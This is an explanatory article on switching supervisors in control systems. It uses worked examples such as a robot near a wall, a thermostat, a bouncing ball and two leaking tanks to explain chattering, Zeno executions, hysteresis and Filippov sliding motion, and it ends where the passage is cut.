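# Zeno behaviour, chattering and hysteresis in switching between a task policy and a fallback controller

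## What is a switching supervisor, and what can go wrong at its threshold?

A switching supervisor is the logic in a control system that decides, at each moment, which of several controllers drives the machine. Its usual purpose is safety. The task policy is the controller that performs the task, and is often a neural network whose behaviour nobody can fully verify. The fallback is a simpler controller that engineers trust to keep the machine safe or bring it back to safety. The supervisor switches to the fallback when the machine's state crosses a threshold, and later returns control to the task policy.

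If the task policy pushes the state over the threshold and the fallback pushes it back, control can switch between them many times a second, which engineers call chattering. An idealised model can even have solutions with infinitely many switches in a finite time, called Zeno executions. The standard remedy is hysteresis, which uses one threshold for taking control from the task policy and another, further back on the safe side, for returning it.

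### A delivery robot and its fallback

Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) built a supervisor of this kind in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, for a parcel robot that must stay within 1 metre of its planned path. Their task policy is a neural network that imitates recordings of a human driver. Their fallback steers towards a point further along the path. This rule is simple enough that the team could compute in advance a set of states from which it provably brings the robot back without crossing the 1-metre line. Every 50 milliseconds, the supervisor predicts the state that the network's proposed command would lead to, and allows the command only if that state is in the set. Otherwise the fallback drives until the robot is close to the path again. In three runs on an urban test track, breaks in the path data triggered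 the fallback at the start and finish. Apart from that, it took over three times, for no longer than 1.05 seconds each time, and the robot never strayed more than 0.42 metres from the path.

Engineers call this arrangement the Simplex architecture. The task policy is also called the high-performance, advanced or nominal controller, and the fallback is also called the high-assurance, baseline or backup controller. A shield is a supervisor or filter that overrides a learned policy's actions to keep the system safe. The mode is the controller the supervisor has currently selected, and the switching surface is the set of states at which the mode changes.

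The switching surface has to lie short of the danger. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) separates admissible states, which break no safety rule, from recoverable states, from which the fallback can keep the system safe indefinitely. A robot moving at full speed towards a wall ten centimetres away is in an admissible state but probably not a recoverable one, because it cannot stop in time. A common method is to shrink the recoverable set by the furthest the state can move in one time step, and to switch at the edge of the smaller set. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues did this in *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) for an earlier robot with a top speed of 1 metre per second and a control period of 0.05 seconds. They reduced the limit on the robot's distance from the path by 0.05 metres, from 0.681 to 0.631.

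All this determines when the fallback takes over, but not when it should return control to the task policy. The simplest answer is to use the same surface in both directions. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) mentions such a rule as a simple precaution against effects missing from the model. Under this rule, a stabilising backup controller is in control whenever the state is outside the safe set. The problem with a single surface is easier to see with a notation for systems that both move smoothly and switch.

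### The hybrid automaton

The state of a system is the list of numbers that, together with the controls, determines what happens next. For the delivery robot, these numbers are its distance from the path and its heading relative to the path. Once a controller is running, every state has a velocity, which is the direction and speed at which the state changes. Together, these velocities make up the controller's velocity field. A supervised system has one velocity field for each mode, and the supervisor selects which one applies.

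A hybrid automaton models both the state and the mode of a system. Johansson, Lygeros and Sastry, in *Modeling of Hybrid Systems*, define it by a set of modes, a space of continuous states, a set of starting points, a velocity field and a domain for each mode, a list of possible switches, and a guard and a reset for each switch. The domain is the set of states in which the system may stay in its mode, so the system must switch at the edge of the domain. The guard is the set of states in which a switch may happen. The reset determines what the switch does to the continuous state.

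Their thermostat shows how the pieces fit. The temperature is x, in degrees Celsius, and the heater is either off or on.

| Mode | Rate of change of x | May stay in this mode while | May switch when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heater off | −x | x ≥ 16 | x ≤ 18 |
| Heater on | −x + 25 | x ≤ 22 | x ≥ 20 |

With the heater off at 19 degrees, the room keeps cooling. At 17 degrees the heater may come on or stay off. At 16 degrees it must come on, because further cooling would take the temperature out of the domain. The model leaves the switching point between 17 and 16 degrees open so that it covers a real thermostat whose exact switching temperatures are unknown. Switching the heater doesn't change the temperature, so the reset does nothing. In a bouncing ball, by contrast, each bounce reverses the velocity and multiplies it by a factor below 1. Handing a robot from one controller to another is normally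 like the thermostat, because the handover itself does not move the robot.

At 19 degrees, the heater in this automaton can be on or off, depending on which limit the temperature last reached. This memory keeps the switching slow. Heating from 18 to 20 degrees takes ln(7/5), or about 0.34 units of the model's time, and cooling back takes ln(20/18), or about 0.11, so every full on-off cycle takes at least about 0.44 units.

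Without a gap between the thresholds for switching on and off, a controller can switch back and forth very rapidly. *Hysteresis*, a page of teaching material for the modelling language Modelica, simulates a heater that is on below 295 kelvin and off otherwise. At that temperature the room warms at 5 kelvin per second with the heater on and cools at 20 kelvin per second with it off, so each mode drives the temperature back to the threshold, where the other takes over. The simulated room starts at 300 kelvin and reaches the threshold after about 0.2 seconds. From then on the heater switches so often that a plot of its output against time looks like a filled rectangle, and the simulation takes a very long time to finish.

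### A robot at a single threshold

A single threshold does not always cause this. *Switched systems*, a set of online lecture notes, describes three cases at a switching surface. If both velocity fields point the same way across the surface, the state passes through and the mode changes once. If both point away from it, the state leaves, but the model does not determine on which side. The problem arises when both point towards it, because the state then cannot leave on either side. Supervisors are prone to this last case because the fallback is meant to push the state back.

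The simplest example is a robot near a wall. Let x be its position in metres relative to the switching surface, with the wall at some positive x, and let y be its progress on the task, also in metres. The fallback controls the robot when x is above 0, and the task policy controls it otherwise. The task policy moves the state (x, y) at (+1, +1) metres per second, so the robot makes progress but drifts towards the wall. The fallback moves it at (−2, 0), directly away from the wall without affecting progress. A variant fallback retraces the robot's path at (−2, −2), so each second of fallback undoes two seconds of progress. The example ignores inertia, so either controller sets the velocity instantly.

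A robot that starts at x = −3 reaches the surface in 3 seconds under the task policy. If the task policy then keeps control, x immediately rises above 0, where the fallback should be in control. If the fallback takes over, x immediately falls below 0, where the task policy should be in control. Neither choice is consistent with the rule for any length of time, however short.

A clever schedule of switches does not help either. If x were positive at some moment after the robot's arrival, there would be a last earlier moment at which x was 0. Since then x would have been positive, so the fallback would have been driving and x would have been falling at 2 metres per second. It could not then have risen above 0. A similar argument rules out negative values. So x would have to stay at exactly 0, which requires a velocity of 0, but the only available velocities are +1 and −2. The equations therefore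 have no solution, in the ordinary sense, beyond the third second. The same is true with the variant fallback, because its velocity in x is the same.

Johansson and colleagues warn of a related problem, in which a model has no further solution because it reaches a state where it can neither continue nor switch. They regard this as a sign that the model is incomplete, since the physical system will certainly do something next. A real robot at x = 0 will also do something next.

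### Chattering, Zeno executions and sliding

The real robot's behaviour depends on how often its supervisor decides. The delivery robot's supervisor decides every 50 milliseconds. If one decision falls exactly when x = 0, the task policy drives for one period and takes x to +0.05. The fallback then takes x to −0.05 in one period. The task policy takes two periods to bring x back through 0 to +0.05, and the pattern repeats every 150 milliseconds. The supervisor therefore switches 800 times a minute, with the robot always within 5 centimetres of the surface. This is chattering, which is rapid switching at a finite rate, with a shortest possible interval between switches. It happens in machines and in step-by-step simulations of them.

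Disturbances, like opposed controllers, can cause chattering. *Scalable Safety-Preserving Robust Control Synthesis for Continuous-Time Linear Systems* (2013) considers a design that switches between a performance mode and a safety mode, and finds that a disturbance that alternately pushes the state inwards and outwards near the surface can make the supervisor chatter as fast as the disturbance changes direction. Measurement noise can have a similar effect. Jäger and colleagues note that small fluctuations near the edge of a safe set can repeatedly turn a safety filter's constraints on and off, and they list jerky control, poorer performance and worn actuators among the results.

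A Zeno execution, by contrast, belongs to a model, and contains infinitely many switches before some finite moment, the Zeno time. In the bouncing-ball model, each bounce is shorter than the last by a fixed factor, so infinitely many bounces are over within a few seconds. According to Heymann, Lin and colleagues, in *Analysis of Zeno Behaviors in Hybrid Systems*, a controller can produce the same pattern when it cannot keep a system within limits and switches faster and faster in the attempt. No physical device switches infinitely often, and Henzinger, in *The Theory of Hybrid Automata*, observes that only designs without this defect can be built. Zheng, Lee and Ames (2006), in *Beyond Zeno*, therefore treat a Zeno execution as evidence that the model leaves something out. The ball model, for example, has no mode for a ball at rest on the floor.

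The robot's single threshold can be written as a hybrid automaton in which the task policy has the domain x ≤ 0, the fallback has the domain x ≥ 0, and switches are allowed in both directions at x = 0. This automaton has an especially crude Zeno execution. When the state reaches 0 at 3 seconds, the automaton switches to the fallback, which cannot move the state without leaving its domain. It then switches back to the task policy, which has the same problem, and the switching repeats forever without time advancing past 3 seconds. The definition permits this because it allows several switches at the same instant.

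Chattering approaches sliding motion as the switching gets faster. With a period of 5 milliseconds instead of 50, the robot switches ten times as often and stays within 5 millimetres of the surface. As the period shrinks further, the zigzag approaches a smooth path along x = 0. That path has no separate switches to count, and, as *Switched systems* points out, the motion along it obeys neither controller's equation. Calculating how fast the robot moves along the surface requires a broader definition of a solution, introduced by the mathematician Aleksei Filippov.

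A Zeno execution means the model needs repair, whether or not the machine is at fault. Chattering is a fault in the machine, even when the machine's position stays within bounds. An analysis can show a smooth sliding path while the relay is switching hundreds of times a minute.

### A recovery in fragments

The main safety concern is that chattering interrupts the fallback's recovery. Engineers trust a fallback because of what it does when it runs without interruption. *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (Kim, Menon and colleagues, 2026) assumes such a run in its definition of a backup policy, which must, from any state in its recoverable set, keep the system safe over a whole horizon and finish in a set of states where it can hold the system indefinitely. For the 2025 path tracker, the slowest recovery in simulation took 12.45 seconds, or 249 consecutive control periods, but a chattering fallback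 may get only one period at a time. In the wall example, the fallback drives for 50 milliseconds, loses control for 100, and never completes more than the first step of a recovery. Periods of control this short also occur on hardware. In one test, Jäger and colleagues recorded a fallback that had control for a single period after a jump in the path data, though that was an isolated false alarm.

The danger of these interruptions depends on what the supervisor checks before it returns control to the task policy. In model predictive shielding, one of the methods that Kim and colleagues review, the supervisor lets the task policy act for another interval only if a full recovery would still succeed from the state at the end of that interval. If the model is exact, this check keeps the system safe however often control switches, although the system may stay near the edge of the safe region. An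 exact model is hard to obtain. A check one period ahead kept the 2026 robot within its 1-metre limit in every simulation that used the same equations as the safety proof, but the physical robot exceeded the limit in every configuration tested with that check.

A supervisor that looks only at the present state has less information to act on. Jäger and colleagues warned in 2025 that rapid switching between two controllers can make a system unstable even when each controller is stable by itself. Their supervisor therefore kept the fallback in control for the full 12.45 seconds after every takeover, which sacrificed some speed.

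## How can infinitely many switches fit into a finite time?

Infinitely many switches can happen in a finite time if the intervals between them shrink fast enough. For example, an infinite sequence of intervals of 1 second, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on lasts only 2 seconds in total. Intervals of 1 second, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on also approach zero, but too slowly. Their sum grows without limit, so an execution with these intervals goes on forever.

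An execution of a hybrid automaton is a sequence of time intervals, each with a mode and a path that follows that mode's velocity field. Let τ₀ be the starting time and τ₁, τ₂, τ₃, … the switch times. In *Zeno Hybrid Automata*, Johansson calls an execution Zeno if it has infinitely many switches and the sum (τ₁ − τ₀) + (τ₂ − τ₁) + (τ₃ − τ₂) + … is finite. For an execution that starts at time 0, this sum is the Zeno time.

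An automaton that leaves some switching times open can have both Zeno and non-Zeno executions. Heymann and colleagues therefore call a system Zeno if at least one of its executions is Zeno, and strongly Zeno if all of them are, in which case no choice of switching times avoids Zeno behaviour.

### The bouncing ball

The bouncing ball has a single mode, flight, in which gravity reduces the upward velocity at a constant rate g. Each bounce multiplies the ball's speed by c, the coefficient of restitution. In Johansson's example, g is 10 metres per second squared, c is 1/2, and the ball leaves the floor at 10 metres per second.

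A ball that leaves the floor at speed v takes v/g seconds to reach the top of its flight and the same time to fall back, so the flight lasts 2v/g. The first flight lasts 2 seconds. The ball lands at 10 metres per second and leaves again at 5, so the second flight lasts 1 second, the third half a second, and so on. The total is a geometric series:

2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 2 / (1 − 1/2) = 4 seconds.

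The ball rises 5 metres on the first flight and a quarter as high as the previous flight on each later one, so its height and speed both approach zero as the time approaches 4 seconds. A bouncier ball has a later but still finite Zeno time, which is 20 seconds for c = 0.9.

The same reasoning covers a ball that starts at height h with upward velocity v. It first hits the floor at speed s = √(v² + 2gh), after (v + s)/g seconds. The later flights last 2cs/g, 2c²s/g and so on, which add up to 2cs/(g(1 − c)). The Zeno time is therefore

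v/g + (1 + c)s / (g(1 − c)).

### Two tanks and one hose

Heymann and colleagues devised an example that, unlike the ball, has a supervisor. It uses two leaking water tanks and one hose. The supervisor has to keep the water in each tank above a minimum. It leaves the hose in one tank until the water in the other falls to its minimum, then immediately moves the hose there.

In Johansson's version, if we measure in litres and minutes, tank 1 loses 2 litres per minute and tank 2 loses 3. The hose delivers 4 litres per minute. Both tanks start with 2 litres and have a minimum of 1 litre, and the hose starts in tank 1.

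Tank 1 then gains 4 − 2 = 2 litres per minute while tank 2 loses 3. Tank 2 has 1 litre to spare, so it reaches its minimum after 1/3 of a minute, when tank 1 holds 2⅔ litres. The supervisor moves the hose to tank 2, which now gains 4 − 3 = 1 litre per minute while tank 1 loses 2. Tank 1 has 1⅔ litres to spare, which last 5/6 of a minute. The next switches follow in the same way.

| Time of switch (minutes) | Hose moves to | Tank 1 (litres) | Tank 2 (litres) | Total above the minimums |
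|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (start) | tank 1 | 2.000 | 2.000 | 2.000 |
| 0.333 | tank 2 | 2.667 | 1.000 | 1.667 |
| 1.167 | tank 1 | 1.000 | 1.833 | 0.833 |
| 1.444 | tank 2 | 1.556 | 1.000 | 0.556 |
| 1.722 | tank 1 | 1.000 | 1.278 | 0.278 |
| 1.815 | tank 2 | 1.185 | 1.000 | 0.185 |
| 1.907 | tank 1 | 1.000 | 1.093 | 0.093 |

Suppose the hose has just moved to tank 1, and tank 2 has E litres to spare. Tank 2 loses them in E/3 minutes, while tank 1 gains 2E/3 litres. The hose then moves to tank 2, and tank 1 drains its 2E/3 litres in E/3 minutes, while tank 2 gains E/3 litres. A full cycle takes 2E/3 minutes and leaves a third of the spare water. Each cycle takes a third as long as the one before, so the cycle times form a geometric series. The series starts at minute 1.167, when E is 0.833, and adds up to 0.833 minutes, so the Zeno time is 2 minutes.

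The total gives the same answer more quickly. Wherever the hose is, the two tanks together lose 5 litres per minute and gain 4. The 2 litres above the minimums therefore last exactly 2 minutes. The switches cannot accumulate any earlier, because at each switch one tank holds all the remaining spare water, and a tank can lose at most 3 litres per minute. In general,

Zeno time = (total water above the minimums) / (total outflow − inflow).

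This formula applies when the inflow w is larger than each of the outflows v₁ and v₂ but smaller than their sum. Each full cycle multiplies the spare water by (w − v₁)(w − v₂)/(v₁v₂), which is below 1 exactly when w is less than v₁ + v₂.

An inflow of 4 litres per minute cannot replace an outflow of 5, so no switching rule could keep both tanks above their minimums forever. The supervisor's invariance requirement, that the state always stay in a given set, is therefore impossible to meet. The supervisor follows its rule correctly, and each switch sends water to the tank that needs it. But each switch delays the next shortage by less time than the one before, so the supervisor switches faster and faster.

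Real tanks would fall below their minimums soon after 2 minutes, but the model does not show this because, as Johansson points out, no execution of the automaton goes past the Zeno time. Both tanks are at or above their minimums in every state the automaton can reach, so an engineer who checked only those states would wrongly conclude that the supervisor works.

### Intervals of zero length

The ball and the tanks always spend some time between switches, whereas the model of the robot at a single threshold makes all its switches at the same instant. In *Decentralized Goal Assignment and Trajectory Generation in Multi-Robot Networks*, Panagou, Turpin and Kumar (2014) call the first pattern a genuine Zeno execution, which has a positive interval between every two consecutive switches. They call the second a chattering Zeno execution, in which all the intervals after some switch have length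 zero. The chattering of a real machine is different because it has a finite rate, although opposed controllers can cause both.

The distinction affects the remedy. Panagou and colleagues list two ways to remove chattering Zeno behaviour: letting the state slide along the switching surface and adding hysteresis. Sliding cannot work for the tanks because it would require an average of the two modes' velocities that holds both tanks at their minimums, and every average of those velocities lowers the total by 1 litre per minute.

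*Dynamics and Optimal Control of State-Triggered Affine Hybrid Systems* (Clark, 2024) divides planar systems with genuine Zeno executions into those whose paths are nearly straight close to the accumulation point, as in the tanks, and those whose paths are curved, as in the ball. In its straight-path example, the Zeno time is a linear function of the starting state. Similarly, twice as much spare water in the tanks lasts twice as long, but a ball dropped from rest has to start four times as high to bounce for twice as long.

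The switching rule alone can make an execution Zeno, even when both controllers produce the same motion. In another of Johansson's examples, a variable x rises towards 0 at speed 1 in both modes, and the mode changes whenever x·sin(1/x) changes sign. The sign changes at x = −1/π, −1/(2π), −1/(3π) and so on, so the mode switches infinitely often before x reaches 0.

### When infinite switching is optimal

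A genuine Zeno execution can occur even when the controller's task is possible, unlike in the tank example. A problem that the control engineer A. T. Fuller published around 1960 shows this. A cart moves along a line with position x and velocity y, and a motor sets its acceleration u anywhere between −1 and +1. The task is to bring the cart to rest at x = 0 while minimising the integral of x² over time. This integral penalises distance from the target, not the time taken to stop.

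Stopping at the target in the shortest possible time takes at most one switch. A cart approaching from the left accelerates fully until x = −½y², then brakes fully and stops exactly at 0. Fuller's cost is lowest when the cart approaches faster and brakes slightly later, at about x = −0.445y². The cart then overshoots, turns round, and approaches from the other side by the same rule on a smaller scale. At each switch its speed is about 0.242 times its speed at the previous one, and the intervals between switches shrink by the same factor. After switching at speed 1, the cart switches infinitely many more times and reaches the target in about 1.64 units of time.

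According to *Finsler and sub-Finsler geodesics with chattering* (2025), every optimal path in this problem switches infinitely often, unless the cart starts at rest at the target. Unlike the tanks, the cart reaches its target, and it can stay there with the motor off.

Engineers at first thought Fuller's problem was an oddity. Kupka later proved that infinite switching in finite time is ubiquitous in optimal control problems with enough state variables, as *Packings of Smoothed Polygons* (2024) recounts. *Planar tilting maneuver of a spacecraft* (2015) proves that it occurs when a spacecraft must tilt as quickly as possible.

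A suboptimal solution can be only slightly slower than the optimal one. *Chattering Phenomena in Time-Optimal Control for High-Order Chain-of-Integrator Systems* (2024) compares two solutions to a positioning problem. The optimal solution switches infinitely many times and takes 12.6645 units of time, while the solution from a competing method takes 12.6667, or 0.017% longer.

### Where the switches accumulate

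Johansson proves that an automaton can have a Zeno execution only if its modes form a cycle. Without a cycle, an execution can never return to a mode it has left, so it can switch only finitely many times. A supervisor that never returns control from the fallback therefore cannot be Zeno. If the supervisor does return control, its modes form a cycle, and this condition does not rule out Zeno behaviour.

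If switches leave the continuous state unchanged, as they do when a supervisor only changes controllers, the state must converge to a single point as the switches accumulate. Johansson proves this by assuming that the velocity fields change smoothly enough to keep the speed of the state below some bound K. After any switch, the state can travel at most K times the time left before the Zeno time, and this distance shrinks to zero as the Zeno time approaches. In the tank example, the state converges to the point where each tank holds exactly 1 litre.

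Resets can break this rule. Johansson alters the bouncing ball so that each bounce may also move it between floors at heights 0 and 5, in an irregular order. The bounces still die away in a finite time, but the ball keeps jumping between the floors, so its position never settles.

The state can also converge only to certain points. Johansson states that each limiting state lies on the edge of its mode's domain if each mode can switch only at that edge, resets do not push the state further from the origin, and the execution has finitely many limiting states. If the limiting states of several modes share one continuous state, as they must when there are no resets, the edges of those modes' domains meet there. One tank mode ends where tank 2 reaches 1 litre and the other where tank 1 does, so these edges meet only where both tanks hold 1 litre. The robot's two modes share the whole line x =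 0 as their edge, so its switches can accumulate anywhere along it.

If the edges never meet, a system without resets cannot have a Zeno execution that keeps switching between modes. This rules out Zeno switching in a thermostat that turns on at exactly 18 degrees and off at exactly 20, and a hysteresis band prevents it in a supervisor in the same way. But edges that meet do not guarantee Zeno behaviour. If the hose delivers 6 litres per minute, the edges of the tank modes still meet at the same point, but the total grows by 1 litre per minute and the supervisor switches less and less often.

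### Tests for Zeno behaviour

Heymann and colleagues give an exact test for systems like the tanks, in which every variable changes at a constant rate in each mode and keeps its value at a switch. No variable may fall below zero, and every mode drains at least one. When a variable reaches zero, the system must switch to a mode that does not drain it, and a controller may also switch earlier.

The test considers only the fraction of time the system spends in each mode, not the order of the modes. These fractions determine the average rate at which each variable changes. Every execution is Zeno, which is strong Zeno behaviour, exactly when every choice of fractions gives at least one variable a negative average rate. Otherwise, a controller can stay close to an average with no negative rates and run forever. A computer can check the condition by linear programming. In the tank example, tank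 1 needs the hose for 2/4 of the time and tank 2 for 3/4, which together exceed the time available.

If suitable fractions exist, a particular supervisor may still be Zeno. Heymann and colleagues can rule this out when there are as many variables as modes and the table of rates, read as a matrix, is invertible. In that case, either all executions are Zeno or none are. Otherwise, the outcome can depend on small differences in the starting values. In one of their three-variable systems, starting values of 2, 90 and 130 lead to a Zeno execution, while 1, 90 and 131 do not.

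Another of their examples is relevant to safety supervisors, because designers often want a supervisor that intervenes as little as possible. In this example, a controller that waits until a variable reaches zero before switching is Zeno. A controller that switches earlier, and divides its time among the four modes in the proportions 1/8, 1/8, 1/2 and 1/4, can run safely forever. A designer could let the system approach the danger point for a while before changing to this safe schedule. But a slightly later change would always be less intrusive and still safe, so no safe controller intervenes least.

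*Sufficient Conditions for the Existence of Zeno Behavior*, by Ames, Abate and Sastry, gives a test for planar systems whose velocities vary from place to place. The modes follow each other in a fixed cycle. In each mode, one variable drains to zero while the other fills, and then they exchange roles. The test uses only each mode's velocity at the point where both variables are zero. If in every mode the draining variable falls there, and the filling variable rises more slowly than the other falls, the system has Zeno executions near that point. The point is also locally exponentially stable, which means that nearby states approach it at least geometrically from one switch to the next. The tanks meet the condition, since one variable rises at 2 while the other falls at 3 in the first mode, and one rises at 1 while the other falls at 2 in the second.

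These conditions are sufficient but not necessary. Suppose the filling variable rises 1.5 times as fast as the other variable falls in one mode, and 0.5 times as fast in the next. The first mode does not meet the conditions, but a full cycle still multiplies the state by 0.75, so the execution is Zeno.

The comparison of speeds has to be strict. Goebel and Teel, in *Lyapunov characterization of Zeno behavior in hybrid systems*, describe a one-mode system of this kind in which the two speeds are equal at the zero point. An execution that starts at distance 1 from that point is at distances 1/2, 1/3, 1/4, … after successive switches. The intervals between switches are ln 2, ln(3/2), ln(4/3), …, and their sum grows without limit, as 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … does. The point is stable and attracts every execution, but none of them is Zeno.

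Stability therefore does not imply Zeno behaviour. Lamperski and Ames, in *Lyapunov-Like Conditions for the Existence of Zeno Behavior*, note that an earlier paper had wrongly claimed that it does. Proofs of stability usually rely on a Lyapunov function, a quantity like energy that is zero at the target, positive elsewhere, and never increases. Lamperski and Ames add a second function that acts as a countdown to the next switch. Their test has three main requirements:

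- The Lyapunov function never increases, and at least one switch in each cycle multiplies it by a fixed factor below 1 or by less.
- The countdown is never negative and always decreases between switches.
- Just after a switch, the countdown is at most a constant times some positive power of the Lyapunov function.

Each interval is then at most as long as the corresponding term of a geometric series. For the ball, the Lyapunov function is its energy, and when c = 1/2 each bounce leaves a quarter of it. The countdown is the exact time until the next bounce. Just after a bounce, this time is proportional to the square root of the energy.

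The test applies to systems whose modes form a single cycle, near an isolated Zeno equilibrium. A Zeno equilibrium is a set of points, one in each mode, that the switches map to one another but at which the state's rate of change is not zero. A ball at rest on the floor is one, because a bounce would leave its state unchanged, but gravity still acts on it. Passing the test is sufficient for Zeno behaviour but not, in general, necessary. For mechanical systems with impacts, Lamperski and Ames also prove that Zeno behaviour occurs near an isolated Zeno equilibrium if and only if the coefficient of restitution is below 1 and the force presses the system against the surface it hits. But these equilibria are isolated only in systems with one degree of freedom. In later work, they concede that this rules out most of the interesting mechanical systems thought to be Zeno.

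The hard part of such tests is finding the functions. In *A Sum-of-Squares Approach to the Analysis of Zeno Stability*, Murti and Peet (2013) automate this search when polynomials can describe the system. They look for functions that a computer can certify as positive by writing them as sums of squares. For one system with three modes, they found suitable polynomials of degree 8. They describe the test by Lamperski and Ames as necessary and sufficient, but Lamperski and Ames originally proved only that it is sufficient.

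Goebel and Teel prove a necessary and sufficient condition for uniform Zeno stability. A target set has this property when every execution that starts close enough to it is Zeno and converges to it, in a time that shrinks to zero as the starting point approaches the set. Under mild technical assumptions, this happens exactly when three conditions hold. First, there is a function V that is zero on the set and positive elsewhere, falls by at least 1 per second between switches, and drops further at every switch. Second, executions near the set spend a positive but finite time away from it. Third, none of these executions enters the set between switches.

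V is in effect an upper bound on the time left before the Zeno time. For the bouncing ball, Goebel and Teel use (v + k√(v²/2 + gh))/g, where k is any number greater than √2(1 + c)/(1 − c). At that limit, V would be exactly the ball's remaining time, given by the earlier formula. A slightly larger k makes V drop as required at each bounce. Their theorem guarantees that such a function exists for every uniformly Zeno stable system, but a designer still has to find it.

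One way round this difficulty is to compare a complicated system with a simple one whose behaviour is known. *Lyapunov theory for Zeno stability* does this with systems on a quarter of the plane, like those of Ames and colleagues, and applies the results to walking robots. Moeller and Ames (2026), in *Hybrid Systems as Coalgebras*, generalise the idea with category theory, which studies structures through the maps between them. They treat a Lyapunov function as a map from the system under study to a simple stable one. The same theorem then gives ordinary, exponential or Zeno stability, depending on which simple system is chosen. For mechanical systems with impacts, they use the bouncing ball.

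## How does the system move when both controllers push it towards the switching surface?

If both controllers push the state towards the switching surface, the state slides along it. Its velocity is a weighted average of the two controllers' velocities, with weights that cancel any motion across the surface. With the original fallback, the robot near the wall progresses at 2/3 of a metre per second. With the fallback that retraces the robot's path, the weighted average is zero, so the robot stalls.

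### From ordinary solutions to Filippov solutions

Once the robot near the wall reaches the surface, its equations have no solution in the ordinary sense. *Discontinuous Dynamical Systems* (Cortés, 2009) gives an example in which this result depends on the velocity at a single point. If the velocity of x is −1 when x is above 0 and +1 otherwise, no ordinary solution starts from 0. If the velocity is changed to 0 at x = 0 alone, a solution exists, and the state stays at 0. This definition of a solution is of little use for a real machine, because no sensor can tell whether x is exactly 0.

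A Carathéodory solution must satisfy the equation except during a set of times with total length zero, such as isolated moments. This slightly weaker requirement allows the sharp corner in a path where the supervisor switches once. But a state that stayed at 0 in Cortés's example would violate the equation at all times, so the example still has no Carathéodory solution.

Filippov's definition ignores the velocity on the surface itself and uses the velocities just beside it. On the surface, the state may move with any velocity of the form

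(1 − w) × (task policy's velocity) + w × (fallback's velocity), with w between 0 and 1.

Away from the surface, the state must move with the velocity of the active controller. A Filippov solution is a path without jumps that meets these conditions at all but isolated moments. In Cortés's example, the allowed velocities at x = 0 are all numbers from −1 to +1, including 0, so a state that reaches 0 stays there, whatever velocity the rule gives for x = 0.

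Cortés uses a brick on a ramp to show that Filippov solutions can describe real motion. In the standard model of friction, the force on a moving brick has a constant size and opposes the motion, so it reverses abruptly when the velocity passes through zero. If the coefficient of friction is larger than the tangent of the ramp's angle, a real brick slows down, stops and stays put. The ordinary equation has no such solution, because with friction set to zero at rest, a stationary brick would accelerate downhill. The Filippov solution does stop, because a weighted average of the two opposing friction forces can exactly balance gravity.

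For Filippov solutions to exist, it is enough that the velocities are bounded near every point and do not vary too wildly. For systems with two modes, each linear apart from a constant term, Thuan and Camlibel (2012), in *On the existence, uniqueness and nature of Carathéodory and Filippov solutions*, note that at least one Filippov solution starts from every state. There may be more than one, depending on the directions of the two velocities at the surface.

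### The sliding condition and the sliding velocity

Whether the state can leave the surface depends only on the normal velocity under each controller, which is the component of velocity perpendicular to the surface. We count it as positive when it points towards the fallback's side, where x is above 0 in the wall example.

| Task policy's normal velocity | Fallback's normal velocity | Type of point | What the state does there |
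|---|---|---|---|
| positive | positive | crossing | passes to the fallback's side |
| negative | negative | crossing | passes to the task policy's side |
| positive | negative | attracting | slides along the surface |
| negative | positive | repelling | may leave on either side, or stay |

At an attracting point, suppose the task policy approaches the surface at speed a and the fallback retreats from it at speed b. The state can stay on the surface only if the average has no normal velocity:

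(1 − w)a − wb = 0, so w = a/(a + b).

This weight is the fallback's share of the time, and the task policy has the remaining b/(a + b). The sliding velocity is therefore

(b × task policy's velocity + a × fallback's velocity) / (a + b).

The formula also holds for a curved surface, defined as the set of states where a smooth function g is zero. Then a and b are the rates at which the two controllers change g, as in *Optimal Control of Piecewise-Smooth Control Systems via Singular Perturbations* (Westenbroek, Xiong and colleagues, 2019).

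In the wall example, the task policy approaches at 1 metre per second and the fallback retreats at 2, so the fallback's share is 1/(1 + 2) = 1/3. The task policy makes progress at 1 metre per second and the fallback makes none, so on the surface the robot progresses at 2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × 0 = 2/3 of a metre per second. A robot that starts 3 metres from the surface reaches it after 3 seconds, having made 3 metres of progress. Over the next 6 seconds it makes another 4 metres.

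The chattering robot with a 50-millisecond control period also advances at 2/3 of a metre per second. In each 150-millisecond cycle, the task policy drives for 100 milliseconds and the fallback for 50, and the robot gains 0.1 metres. This matches the sliding velocity exactly because each controller's velocity is constant and the cycle happens to contain a whole number of control periods in the right proportion. With other speeds or periods, a real supervisor only approximates the sliding velocity.

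The formula also implies that a gentle fallback is active for more of the time than a forceful one, because it takes longer to undo each approach. If the fallback in the wall example retreated at 0.5 metres per second instead of 2, its share of the time would rise from 1/3 to 2/3, and the robot's progress would fall by half.

### Stalling on the surface

The variant fallback sends the robot back along its path with velocity (−2, −2). The fallback is still active 1/3 of the time, because its velocity normal to the surface has not changed. The robot's average velocity along the surface is now 2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × (−2) = 0, so it stops where it first reached the surface, although the task policy alone would move it at about 1.4 metres per second and the fallback alone at about 2.8.

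Several fallbacks for the same task policy show how progress depends on both parts of the fallback's velocity.

| Fallback's velocity (x, y), m/s | Fallback's share of time | Progress while sliding, m/s |
|---|---|---|
| (−2, 0) | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| (−0.5, 0) | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| (−2, −2) | 1/3 | 0 |
| (−2, −3) | 1/3 | −1/3 |

With the fallback in the last row, the robot slides backwards along the surface, losing progress. In general, the robot makes net progress only if the task policy gains more per metre of approach than the fallback loses per metre of retreat. A fallback that retraces the robot's path loses exactly as much as the task policy gained, at any speed.

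A complete stall requires the two velocities to point in exactly opposite directions. This need not be a coincidence, because the state can slide to a point where they do. Suppose the task policy heads at 1 metre per second straight for a goal 1 metre beyond the surface, and the fallback again retreats at (−2, 0). Wherever the robot reaches the surface, it slides towards the point on it nearest the goal. There the task policy points straight across the surface and the fallback straight back, so the average velocity is zero and the supervisor keeps switching.

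Such a stop can be harmless or even useful. Cortés describes a robot in a square room that always moves directly away from the nearest wall at speed 1. When it reaches a diagonal of the square, where two walls are equally near, it slides along the diagonal at a speed of about 0.71, because its velocity is the average of two perpendicular velocities. It stops at the centre, although none of the four rules, one for each wall, would stop it there on its own.

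### Properties that sliding can destroy

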